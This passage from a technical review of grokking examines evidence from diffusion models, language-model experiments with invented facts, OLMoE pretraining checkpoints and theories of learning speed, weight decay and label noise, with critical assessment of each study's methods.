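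The variety of natural images may make grokking less likely. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained image-generating models on modular arithmetic with pictures in place of symbols. The models generalised late when each class had one picture, but when each class had four, their accuracy on held-out cases rose sharply before they had fully fit the training data. This fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that larger training sets remove the delay on digits, and suggests that models trained on a full collection of varied photographs are unlikely to show a delay.

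### Whether the causes match

The best evidence for a shared cause is the effect of weight decay on timing. Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, over roughly two orders of magnitude on modular addition and one on digits. When weight decay is strong enough, it evidently controls how long generalisation takes in both settings. But the same relationship holds in linear models that learn no features, so it cannot establish that the networks undergo the same internal change.

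Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity and saw region boundaries migrate during grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition, as they had in image networks. They also found that when they multiplied a digit network's initial weights by eight, its ordinary and adversarial accuracy both rose late. These findings are correlations, though, and weight decay could hasten or delay the migration depending on its strength, so the migration does not follow the steady inverse law for test accuracy.

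Comparisons of the networks' internal representations have mostly found differences. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) looked for loops in the arrangement of hidden features, since a network that has learned modular addition places the numbers on a circle. On modular arithmetic, the measure of the longest-lasting loop changed sharply at grokking. On MNIST, with initial weights of various sizes, it rose slowly and noisily, and no dominant loop formed. The missing loop is unsurprising because digits have no natural circular order, but the lack of a sharp change suggests that the digit network's internal representation improved gradually, as its test accuracy did.

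Prakash and Martin likewise found that the two kinds of network memorise differently. Before grokking, at least one layer of the digit network still looked nearly random, whereas nearly all layers of the modular-addition network looked strongly overfitted at every stage, even when its test accuracy was highest.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) used an optimiser that seeks weights whose loss changes little when they are slightly disturbed. The optimiser shortened the delay before generalisation both on modular arithmetic and in Liu and colleagues' natural-data set-ups, which use enlarged weights and small training sets. This does not settle whether the two kinds of grokking share a mechanism. The paper acknowledges that the core mechanisms are hard to isolate on the natural datasets, where nobody knows which internal features to look for.

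## Evidence from language models

Researchers have looked for grokking in language models in two ways. Some train small transformers on a fixed set of facts for many passes, which is close to the 2022 experiment. Others study pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and sees most of it only once. The small transformers grok, but mostly on invented or generated facts. The pretraining studies show that models learn some abilities later than others, which is much weaker evidence of grokking.

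### Two-step inferences from invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a transformer can combine two facts stored in its weights without writing out the step between them. For example, a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" should complete "Barack's wife is born in" with "1964". They used invented entities to control every fact the model saw. The main experiment used 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 facts in all.

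The training set contained all 40,000 basic facts. It also contained some of the two-step inferences that follow from 95% of them (the familiar facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) never appeared in any training inference.

The eight-layer transformer fitted over 99% of its training data within about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out inferences from familiar facts was at most 9.2% until then, but approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking in the original sense, with a fixed training set and held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples. On inferences from isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

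### Why the ratio matters

The speed of generalisation depended on φ, the number of training inferences per familiar basic fact. The main run used φ = 7.2. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on held-out inferences before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was almost no delay. When Wang and colleagues kept φ at 9 and added more entities, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same.

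They explain this with Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency. A memorising circuit has to store every basic fact and every training inference, which comes to 1 + φ items per basic fact. A circuit that follows the rule stores each basic fact once for the first step and at most once more for the second, or at most 2 items per basic fact. The memorising circuit therefore stores 8.2 items per basic fact at φ = 7.2 and 19 at φ = 18, compared with at most 2 for the rule-following circuit. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of entities. Stronger weight decay also made the model generalise sooner, as the theory predicts.

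Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on a critical data distribution, not on a critical data size as earlier work held. Their findings conflict with that work less than they suggest. In modular addition, the circuit that implements the rule needs the same capacity however many examples there are, so adding examples always favours it over memorisation. In Wang and colleagues' task, the rule-following circuit has to store the facts themselves, so the capacity it needs grows with the number of entities, and any critical data size should grow too.

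Their experiments also leave open whether the ratio itself matters. Each familiar fact leads to an entity with about 19 familiar facts of its own, so about 19 inferences are possible per basic fact. Training at φ = 7.2 therefore covers about 38% of all possible inferences, and training at φ = 18 covers about 95%. In this design, the ratio is proportional to the share of possible inferences used for training, and the equivalent share was already known to control the delay in modular arithmetic. Giving each entity 40 facts instead of 20 would halve the coverage at the same ratio, which would separate the effect of the ratio from that of coverage.

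### Why isolated facts stay isolated

To find out how the model computes answers, Wang and colleagues ran it on two inputs that differed in one symbol, copied a single internal state from one run into the other, and recorded how often the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) and the upper layers looked up the fact about her. Before grokking, the intermediate entity could already be read from the middle of the network but had little influence on the answer, and the second look-up formed late.

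This explains the failure on isolated facts. The layers of an ordinary transformer do not share weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training does not reward storing that copy if the fact is never used in the second step during training. Sharing weights across layers improved accuracy on inferences from isolated facts.

To decide which of two entities is older, a model can look up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. A transformer trained on such comparisons also grokked, and it succeeded even on isolated facts, which it had stored but never practised using. The same training procedure can therefore produce a rule that applies to every stored fact or only to facts the model has practised using, depending on which layers have to use the facts.

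Later work casts doubt on the link between the late rise in accuracy and the generalising circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share weights across layers. On familiar data, a model that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as one that had, so the paper describes grokking as fitting memorised facts into a structure that already exists. It also reports that a grokked model may not use the generalising circuit, and that the circuit can form without grokking. The difference in architecture may explain the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Either way, a late rise in accuracy does not prove that a model has learned to chain facts.

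### Real questions with generated facts

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to extend the result to real facts using 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The collection has only one inferred fact for every two basic facts. A transformer trained on the original comparison questions fitted them perfectly but showed no late improvement on new ones.

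A low ratio of inferred to basic facts is hard to avoid with real data. Abramov and colleagues show that if facts connect entities at random, the ratio for chains of n steps is at most about bⁿ⁻¹, where b is the average number of facts per entity. For two-step questions the limit is about b, and most entities in real datasets have few recorded facts. The storage argument also does not predict that a model will learn composition at a ratio of 0.5, because memorising takes 1.5 items per basic fact and the two-step circuit can take just as many.

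They therefore used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to generate more facts and questions, then trained on short statements of the form "Louvre Museum, country, France".

| | Comparison questions | Composition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original basic facts and inferred facts | 120 and 60 | 200 and 100 |
| After expansion | 1,000 and 8,000 | 800 and 5,000 |
| Ratio after expansion | 8 | 6.25 |
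| Accuracy on familiar facts | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy on isolated facts | 96% | 7% |
| Accuracy on isolated facts without expansion | 59% | 3% |
| Accuracy of o1-mini | 88% | 32% |

As in the experiments with invented facts, the grokked model generalizes to isolated facts on comparison questions but not on composition questions. The 95–100% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA reported in the abstract holds only for comparison. On composition questions about isolated facts, the grokked model did far worse than o1-mini, although o1-mini had probably been trained on the relevant Wikipedia pages.

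The original, natural items made up at most 2% of the comparison training data and 5% of the composition training data. The comparison facts covered places in five countries, and a typical question asked whether two places are in the same country, which a guess gets right half the time. A name such as "Paris Louvre Museum" may also reveal the country. When the model was trained on full Wikipedia paragraphs, it learned more slowly and improved only modestly on isolated facts.

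The experiment also cannot show that the ratio caused the improvement, because raising it from 0.5 to 8 increased the number of comparison questions from 60 to 8,000, and Abramov and colleagues did not test a large dataset with a low ratio. They write that false generated facts can help by pushing the model to rely on the relations between facts, but they do not compare true generated facts with false ones. They do show that a small collection of real questions can be expanded into a mostly synthetic task on which a transformer generalises.

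### Sentence structure and a run that never grokked

Grammar is another test case because many grammatical rules depend on sentence structure rather than on which words are adjacent. In "the keys to the cabinet are lost", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. Murty, Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that ordinary transformers learn such hierarchical structure late in training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* describes their paper as extending grokking to language-like synthetic tasks. The data were generated from known rules, so the result is closer to those on modular addition than to results on ordinary text.

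Long training does not always produce grokking, as a much smaller task shows. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers to add and subtract single-digit numbers written out as characters, withholding the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A network with 1,460 weights solved all four, but larger ones, including one with 10.6 million weights, learned all the other problems and failed on these. They then trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok. It was tested ten times on each withheld problem and never answered correctly.

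Barron and White suggest that memorisation may be a lasting solution for a large network. Their long run is weak evidence for this, because they lowered the learning rate to 0.000001 and kept weight decay at 0.1. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for this code, weight decay then shrinks the weights by one part in ten million per step, or about 14% over the whole run. In the experiment with invented facts, where the learning rate was 100 times higher, the same shrinkage took about 15,000 steps, about as long as that model needed to fit its training data. In terms of weight decay, the long run therefore stopped where the wait for grokking normally begins. It was also a single run with four test problems.

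### What could count as grokking in a single pass

Pretraining has no fixed training set for the model to fit first and no held-out examples of the same kind. In Nanda and colleagues' five-digit addition experiment, grokking disappeared when every training example was new. The loss on text in the training corpus that the model has not yet reached is a test loss. The overall loss also averages over many skills, so it can fall smoothly while the model learns individual skills at different times.

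Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining must therefore choose substitutes for "fitted" and "generalised". Both choices affect how long the delay between the two is, and whether it appears at all. One option is to follow a single ability. Lv, Xie and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models learn to copy earlier text in a grokking-like way, as induction heads form. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* objects that such work does not keep the usual split between training and test examples.

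### Delays reported in OLMoE

The largest study so far, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), examined OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose training checkpoints are public. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each input to a few of them. The study used ten checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 1.1 million and covered maths, code, common-sense questions and chemistry.

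For each domain, Li and colleagues took 10,000 passages from the training corpus and report using 10,000 test samples. These samples cannot be distinct questions in every domain, because the coding benchmark, HumanEval+, has only 164 problems.

They measured memorisation by the loss ℓ on a passage, averaged over its tokens (words or parts of words). A passage counts as memorised from step t* if every checkpoint t from then on satisfies

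ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ,

where T is the final checkpoint. The loss must therefore be low and already close to its final value. They set δ to 0.05 and adjusted ε in each domain so that 20–25% of the passages qualified before the final checkpoint.

To measure generalisation, the study first gave each checkpoint light instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A test question counts as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model answers it with average accuracy above 80% and makes at most one error.

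They then grouped the training passages by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when it learned them. A language-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, scored how similar each training group was to each test group. A matching algorithm paired the groups one to one to maximise total similarity. For maths, they present four pairs.

| Training loss settles at step | Test answers settle at step | Delay in steps |
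|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different groups go through it at different times. They accept that the familiar kind, in which a model memorises most of the data together and later gets most test examples right together, does not occur in pretraining.

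### Why these delays may not be grokking

OLMoE can have a low loss on a passage without having memorised it. In their checks on the chemistry data, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds ε from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, whereas the probability for a memorised passage would be close to 100%. Since they chose ε to admit about a quarter of the passages, their "memorised" passages are better described as the easiest to predict.

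At step 5,000, OLMoE was less than 0.5% of the way to the last checkpoint, so it had probably not yet seen most of the passages in the first group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reach a low loss on text before training on it, and that earlier work might count this as generalisation. That is the natural reading, and it means the reported delay is between two kinds of generalisation, predicting easy new text and the harder task of answering benchmark questions.

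The grouping itself also gives the curves the shape of grokking. Suppose a model learns 100 new test questions at each of nine checkpoints and forgets none. Its accuracy on all 900 questions rises in a straight line, but if the questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which they were learned, each group's accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at that checkpoint. With multiple-choice questions, even lucky guesses would produce part of such a jump, because the grouping selects questions the model happened to answer correctly from some checkpoint on.

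The flat training loss, like the later jump in accuracy, follows from how the groups were formed. A passage enters a group only if its loss stays within 0.05 of its final value from that group's date onwards, so the group's loss must level off at that date. A better test would date the questions in one training run and plot their accuracy in another.

The length of the delays depends on how passages are paired with test groups. Li and colleagues concentrate on passages memorised early, which makes positive delays more likely. If there are nine possible dates for the test groups, a random pairing would give four positive delays about one time in five. But random pairing would also tend to give shorter delays for passages memorised later, whereas the reported delays get longer. The selection of early passages could therefore explain the positive delays, but not this trend. The trend may mean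 that harder text goes with harder questions, as Li and colleagues propose, but it is based on only four pairs in one domain, with checkpoints about 120,000 steps apart.

Instruction tuning adds another difficulty. Before the maths test, each checkpoint was trained for three epochs on MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems with solutions. A later checkpoint may score higher because it learns more from this tuning rather than because it could already solve the problems. Li and colleagues removed the 10% of test samples that the model seemed most likely to have seen in pretraining, but this filter does not address what the model learned during tuning.

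*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* also criticises the use of tuned models and says that the study defines grokking by training loss alone, without a validation split. The second criticism is slightly unfair, because the definition also includes benchmark accuracy. But it mostly holds, because benchmark questions are not held-out examples of the pretraining task. Gning and Dohmatob point out that similar learning curves can have different causes, and here even the similarity is due in large part to the grouping.

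### Routing between experts

Li and colleagues also looked for internal changes after the loss had settled. Their first measure compares the routes that two passages take through the network. In each layer, they list the experts in order of routing weight until the list covers 70% of the total weight. They join the lists from all layers into one string, then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's string into the other's. If one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3 and 5, they differ by one expert in that layer.

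The average distance between passages in the same domain fell after their loss had settled. It fell most in the early layers and rose in the last one. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model shifting from processing each passage separately to sharing computation across passages, which would resemble a general circuit replacing memorised answers. The change was small, since the average over all domains stayed between about 525 and 555.

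The second measure follows one passage from layer to layer. Each expert has a vector of router weights, and the average of these vectors, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert, summarises its route through a layer. With L layers and c_l for the cosine similarity between the summaries of layers l and l + 1, the measure is

C = 1 − (1/(L − 1)) · Σ c_l / max c_l.

They call this pathway consistency, although a higher C in this formula means less consistent routing. They report that consistency rises with test accuracy, so their correlations presumably use the opposite sign.

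Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy across the four domains, between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. Training loss correlated much more weakly, with values near zero in maths and code. But the calculation used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The maths result probably rests on four checkpoints, because all the rank correlations given for it are values that four checkpoints with one tie can produce. While accuracy is rising, anything that changes steadily will correlate with it, including the step number. The measures may still be useful for monitoring training, but these correlations do not establish that shared routes cause generalisation.

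The preprint of the study, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), describes a series of checks:

- The fall in distance persisted when the routing cutoff varied from 50% to 80%, ε from 1.5 to 2.0 and δ from 0.03 to 0.05.
- Doubling the number of directions available to LoRA hardly changed the correlations on common-sense questions.
- Distances between maths passages and code passages showed no steady fall, which argues against a general change in routing.
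- How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

Li and colleagues trained a second model, nanoMoE, with 55 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens of web text. The distance again fell after the loss settled, and both measures again correlated strongly with accuracy. They tested this model without instruction tuning, which is a good answer to the objection about tuning, but only for routing. None of the checks involved regrouping the test questions or changing the pairing, so the reported delays remain as uncertain as before.

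A theorem accompanying the measurements bounds the test error of a one-layer mixture of experts, and the bound is lower when the routing pattern is simpler. The proof assumes that the router is fixed and that the experts stay close to their starting weights, as in the lazy regime. The theorem can therefore compare fixed routing patterns, but it explains neither why routing changes during training nor when accuracy rises.

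### A split based on exposure

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tests a model without instruction tuning. It uses BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, the researchers extracted the phrase that contains the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the pretraining text, the pair counted as exposed. The exposed pairs stand in for training examples and the others for test examples.

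The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens, stopping after 2,000 steps to observe the early rise in accuracy. In the 60-million-parameter model, exposed pairs usually reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before unexposed ones, depending on the type of grammar and the random seed. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced lags as large. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences in a pair generally rose with accuracy, so a sharp threshold did not create the whole effect.

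This design is cleaner than dating each question by when the model learns it, because exposure does not depend on the model's answers. But it has a selection effect. Only six of BLiMP's 67 test types met the study's conditions, which included a measurable rise within 2,000 steps, and the researchers then dropped one of the six because it showed no lag. The conditions did not require exposed pairs to come first, so finding that order in five of the six is still a meaningful result for tests of this kind.

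The lag is harder to interpret as memorisation followed by generalisation. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens tend to contain common words, and a model learns common words earlier. Random splits control for group size but not for word frequency. The exposure count also covers the entire run, so some "exposed" phrases may have first appeared in training after the model could already judge them correctly. Matching the two groups for word frequency and counting only phrases seen before each checkpoint would test whether exposure itself matters.

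The internal changes also differ from those in small arithmetic networks. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state on the ungrammatical sentence from its state on the grammatical one. The effective rank of these differences was higher after generalisation than before it, so they were spread over more directions. This measure therefore did not show compression, the most widely reported sign of grokking on synthetic tasks. In modular addition, by contrast, the embedding matrix is eventually concentrated in a few directions. The two results could still share a mechanism, because they measure different quantities and a language model has many words and constructions to represent.

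The question would be easier to settle if developers pretrained models on the same text many times. The models would again have a fixed training set to overfit, and researchers could measure the delay in generalization as usual, on held-out text of the same kind.

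## Does grokking need a theory of its own?

Grokking is well established only in small networks trained many times on the same examples, and nearly all the clear cases come from synthetic tasks. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it needs a theory of its own.

### What researchers have studied

The survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in June 2026, is the broadest review of the subject. They searched Semantic Scholar for papers that cite the 2022 experiment and have "grokking" in the title or abstract, and found 241. They read the abstracts, skimmed the papers that looked relevant and kept 45, then added related work they came across while organising the findings.

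Their table of tasks lists 34 studies. Of these, 31 used at least one synthetic task, and 19 used modular addition. Nine used a natural dataset, and seven of those used the MNIST digits. The table leaves out the modular-addition study by Nanda and colleagues, and it lists Humayun and colleagues only under CIFAR-100, although they also trained networks on digits, other photographs and modular addition. A few such corrections would not change the imbalance towards synthetic tasks.

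These figures don't measure how rare grokking is. Someone who trains an ordinary image network and sees no delay has little reason to mention "grokking" in an abstract, so the search would miss the result.

Bertolotti and Cazzola review eleven proposed mechanisms and conclude that no single one fully explains grokking. They suggest that several may act at different stages of one training run. For example, the lazy regime might first lead a network to memorise, and weight decay or slingshots might later discourage the memorising circuits.

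This is a safe conclusion, but there are fewer than eleven rival theories. The survey treats the discovery of well-organised features as a version of another mechanism, the move to simpler solutions. Other mechanisms explain different parts of grokking. The lazy regime explains why a network fails at first, and a preference for large margins explains why it eventually succeeds, so neither could replace the other. Each set-up may also have its own main cause, which is a different claim from several causes acting in every run.

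Counting papers cannot settle whether generalisation requires weight decay. The survey lists three papers that found it necessary and eight that found it unnecessary. But the three include a paper by Liu and colleagues in which networks trained on molecules improved late without any weight decay. Golechha's paper is among the eight, although its networks, trained on digits, did have weight decay and a reward for larger weights outweighed it.

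### The argument from rarity

If every large language model went through a long plateau before it generalised, an explanation that showed how to shorten the plateau would save a great deal of money, even if we learned nothing else from it. If the plateau never occurs in practice, the explanation is valuable only for what we can learn from it about other networks.

Jeffares and van der Schaar made essentially this argument in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (ICML 2025). They class grokking as an edge case, a phenomenon that challenges intuition but plays little part in real applications. Their other examples are double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could learn equally well if trained alone. At three leading conferences in 2024, 389 accepted papers mentioned at least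 one of the three, though the count does not separate out grokking.

Their main evidence that grokking is rare is that it has needed small algorithmic datasets or enlarged initial weights. They cite work by Dziri and colleagues on multi-step reasoning as an example of a failed attempt to find it in a realistic setting. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite the same work as the discovery of a grokking-like phenomenon, so it is weak support for either view. The later study of OLMoE challenges the claim of rarity more directly, but the delays it reports may not be grokking.

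The lack of grokking sightings is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers who stop training early would never see a late improvement. The argument is still strong for models trained on most of their text only once. It is weaker for small scientific datasets, because researchers may train on them for many passes. Even there, grokking may be something to avoid rather than explain. Xu and colleagues conclude from their work on ridge regression that grokking results from specific training conditions, and that avoiding it requires no fundamental change to the model or the learning algorithm.

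### Narrow and broad explanations

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying grokking, but to use it to test broad theories of deep learning instead of inventing narrow hypotheses that fit only grokking. They borrow this distinction from the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticised scientists for patching a theory after each failure in ways that made no new predictions.

To show how easy it is to find a narrow hypothesis, they rounded the weights of a network and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test accuracy through a grokking run, and a similar count tracked test performance in a case of double descent. Neither count used the test labels. This works because the count indirectly measures weight size. Most weights start close to zero, which is not prime, and some later grow large enough to round to 2 or 3.

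The parody is a fair warning about progress measures. Several measures that researchers have proposed for grokking also track test accuracy in the runs they were based on, but Golechha's stopped tracking it when Prakash and Martin trained for longer.

A broad explanation, by contrast, changes what people expect in other settings. Statisticians used to teach that test error falls and then rises as a model becomes more complex. An engineer who relied on this would stop enlarging a model at the first sign of overfitting. Double descent showed that the error can fall again as the model keeps growing, so the old principle needed revision.

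Nobody can sort explanations in this way with much confidence beforehand. Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that the judgement is partly subjective, but reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random choice. That is reasonable, but one of the by-products they praise, the stable softmax of Prieto and colleagues, came from asking why some networks fail to grok without regularisation. That question was rather narrow by their own standard, yet it led to the discovery of a numerical fault in a function that nearly every classifier uses.

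### What the delay is good for

In ordinary training, a network fits its training data and generalises at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which internal changes serve which purpose. Grokking separates the two by thousands of steps, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a "useful microscope for generalization theory". In modular addition, researchers also know the correct rule and can check a network on every cell of the addition table. The experiments are cheap too, which Jeffares and van der Schaar count in favour of such phenomena, since few academic groups can afford to train models with billions of weights.

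Theories can also differ in what they predict about the delay. Stronger weight decay shortens the delay in ridge regression but lengthens it in Gning and Dohmatob's model. Both models can end with near-perfect test performance, so final performance would not distinguish them, but measuring the delay at different levels of weight decay would.

The length of a single delay is much less informative. Even Gning and Dohmatob's small model has a second slow process besides the growth of the useful feature. If the two weights that multiply each other start at different sizes, the difference between their squares fades over a time inversely proportional to the weight decay. Either process could cause a plateau of 10,000 steps, and we could only tell which one did by measuring how the plateau's length changes with signal strength and weight decay.

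Some researchers also hope that studying grokking will help them foresee sudden changes in what AI systems can do. If a measurement could detect hidden progress in small networks, a similar one might give early warning in large ones. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) make the related argument that developers may need to be sure a model is safe before they scale it up beyond their ability to control it, which requires a theory of how networks generalise. Early warning remains a hope so far, because the most detailed progress measures require knowing the answer in advance, and at least one measure without that requirement also rises in networks that never grok.

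It is less clear that modular addition can test a general theory, which is how Jeffares and van der Schaar want to use it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom, a simple system that gives intuition about complicated ones, and their examples include work on modular arithmetic. Yet they expect the eventual theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". If they are right, a theory could fail on a 97 × 97 addition table and still be correct about language models. Anyone who uses grokking to refute a general theory must first show that the theory was meant to cover networks trained on such small tasks.

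### Learning speeds

A middle position is that grokking needs an explanation, but not a separate one. Davies and colleagues argue that grokking and double descent are the same process, in which a network first learns patterns that are quick to pick up but generalise poorly, and later comes to rely on patterns that take longer to learn but generalise well.

A pattern here is any way of getting answers right, such as a rule of thumb, a memorised list or the true rule. The share of training examples that a pattern gets right at time t is

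p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b))),

an S-shaped curve with maximum γ, midpoint b and speed α. The network gets a training example right if at least one of its patterns does. Each pattern also has a score g for how well it generalises. If several patterns cover an example, the model averages their scores, unless one pattern is "preferred", in which case only that pattern's score counts.

Davies and colleagues model learning with three kinds of pattern: a heuristic that is learned quickly and generalises well, a memorising pattern that is learned slightly more slowly and generalises badly, and a pattern that is learned slowly, generalises well and is preferred over the other two. If the heuristic works on many examples, test accuracy rises, dips and rises again, as in double descent. If it works on only a few, the first rise nearly vanishes and the curve looks like grokking.

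The model depends heavily on this preference. Suppose memorisation covers every training example with g = 0, and the true rule, with g = 1, eventually covers every example too. Without a preference, the average score is 0.5, so test accuracy can never exceed 50%. With a preference for the rule, it reaches 100%. But the model does not explain why training should favour the rule, which theories of weight norm and circuit efficiency try to explain. It also does not derive the speeds, so changing b, for example from 1,000 to 100,000, can produce a delay of any length.

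### What the comparison predicts

The account did lead Davies and colleagues to look for a small early peak in test accuracy, which Power and colleagues had not reported. Such a peak should exist if grokking resembles double descent. It appears on modular division because the network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero. These equations make up one in 97 entries in the table, so getting them right raises accuracy from the 1% expected by chance to about 2%.

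Accuracy on the remaining equations then falls below chance. For any nonzero dividend, each nonzero answer occurs exactly once, so an answer the network has memorised for one divisor is always wrong for the others. Power and colleagues had doubted the link with double descent because this dip seemed to be absent, but it is easy to miss except on a logarithmic scale.

The second prediction was that grokking should also appear as networks get larger. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As predicted, test accuracy rose at larger widths than training accuracy did. However, larger networks often learn faster, so after the same number of steps they may just be further along the usual learning curve. Training every network until its test accuracy stopped changing would be a better test. Song and Ye's results also fit poorly with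 the idea that size plays the same role as time, since some of their small transformers generalised with no delay.

Weight decay is also hard for the unified account to explain. Davies and colleagues note that it can prevent a network from learning slow features in double descent, but makes generalisation come sooner in grokking. They speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorisation. That may be true, but the theory of learning speeds does not predict it.

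*Two Speeds of Learning* goes further by measuring the processes it compares. It separates a network's final layer, the readout, from the features that the earlier layers supply. It judges the features by the smallest number of random directions that keeps the classes separable at least half the time. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, this number fell steadily, and between 5% and 50% of the fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the readout was adjusting in directions that suited the training examples better than the test examples. This bias was much smaller in control runs that did not grok. These measurements show slow features and a fast readout, and they count against any strict version of the lazy-to-rich account in which features stay fixed until the end of the plateau.

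The same measurements weaken the claim that grokking and double descent are one process. In one case of double descent caused by wrong training labels, the features got worse as test accuracy fell, and the wrong labels came to dominate the readout's updates during the recovery. The features also got worse during the plateau in Liu and colleagues' digit experiment, but both the delay and the damage to the features disappeared with standard initial weights and the full training set. The "two speeds" description fits all of these runs, even though the slow process helps in some and does harm in others.

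Differences in learning speed also cannot explain why a network generalises well after fitting every wrong label, as *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) points out. The true rule does not produce those labels, so the network must still be memorising them, and the theory does not explain why memorising them does not harm the network's other predictions.

A theory that united grokking and double descent would still not answer Jeffares and van der Schaar, because they regard double descent as another edge case. It usually disappears with suitable regularisation, and it may depend on measuring complexity by the number of weights. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that their U-shaped test loss curves do not conflict with double descent, because the curves plot loss against weight norm.

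A theory of learning speeds predicts most when researchers measure the speeds separately from the delay. Song and Ye came close to this when they separately timed how long models took to memorise random answers and how long they took to learn modular division.

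## What the solved models leave out of natural data

Song and Ye could time memorisation and rule learning separately because they had chosen the rule, but natural data have no known rule. Nisch (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, notes that theorists have made progress by simplifying the task or the network, but that no general theory yet explains which features a nonlinear network learns.

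The table compares seven common simplifications with natural data. The proofs for linear models cover ridge regression and a weak feature among noise. The small-norm theorems cover nonlinear networks that fit the training data first and simplify later, and the Fourier theories cover the features that networks learn in modular arithmetic.

| | Linear proofs | Small-norm theorems | Fourier theories | Natural data |
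|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Yes | Only to prove good test performance | Yes | Rarely, and nobody knows it |
| Clean labels | Yes | Any labels the network can fit | Mostly | Errors and true exceptions |
| One skill | Yes | Not required | Yes | Many, from common to rare |
| Known symmetry | Not required | Not required | Yes, in most | Approximate, such as small shifts of an image |
| Repeated examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but seldom in pretraining |
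| Shallow network | No hidden layer | Any depth in general, shallow in the complete proofs | Two layers | Often dozens of layers |
| Simple optimiser | Gradient descent | Gradient descent in tiny steps | Gradient descent in tiny steps, or an idealised end state | Adaptive steps on random batches |

Depth and the optimiser probably matter least. Kim's law for weight decay was derived from a linear model, yet it predicted how the grokking delay varies in a nonlinear network. The lack of repetition matters a great deal for models that see their text once, but researchers can fix this by training on a small collection many times. They cannot give natural data an exact rule, a single skill or a symmetry.

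### Errors and exceptions

Once a network has learned the rule for modular addition from correctly labelled data, it can forget every answer it memorised, because the rule gives the same answers. Natural data also contain labels that don't follow from any rule. A network should forget the errors among them but keep the true exceptions.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues trained a two-layer network with squared activation on half of the addition table modulo 97. They first replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones, which made about 1,600 of them wrong. The result depended on weight decay.

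| Weight decay | Training accuracy, wrong answers included | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Falls to chance | Rises to 100%, then falls to chance |

With no weight decay, the network learned the rule but also reproduced the wrong answers in its training data. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the correct answers even for pairs that had wrong answers in training, so it scored higher on the test set than on the training set. With a weight decay of 20, the weights kept shrinking after the network had generalised, until it could no longer do the task at all.

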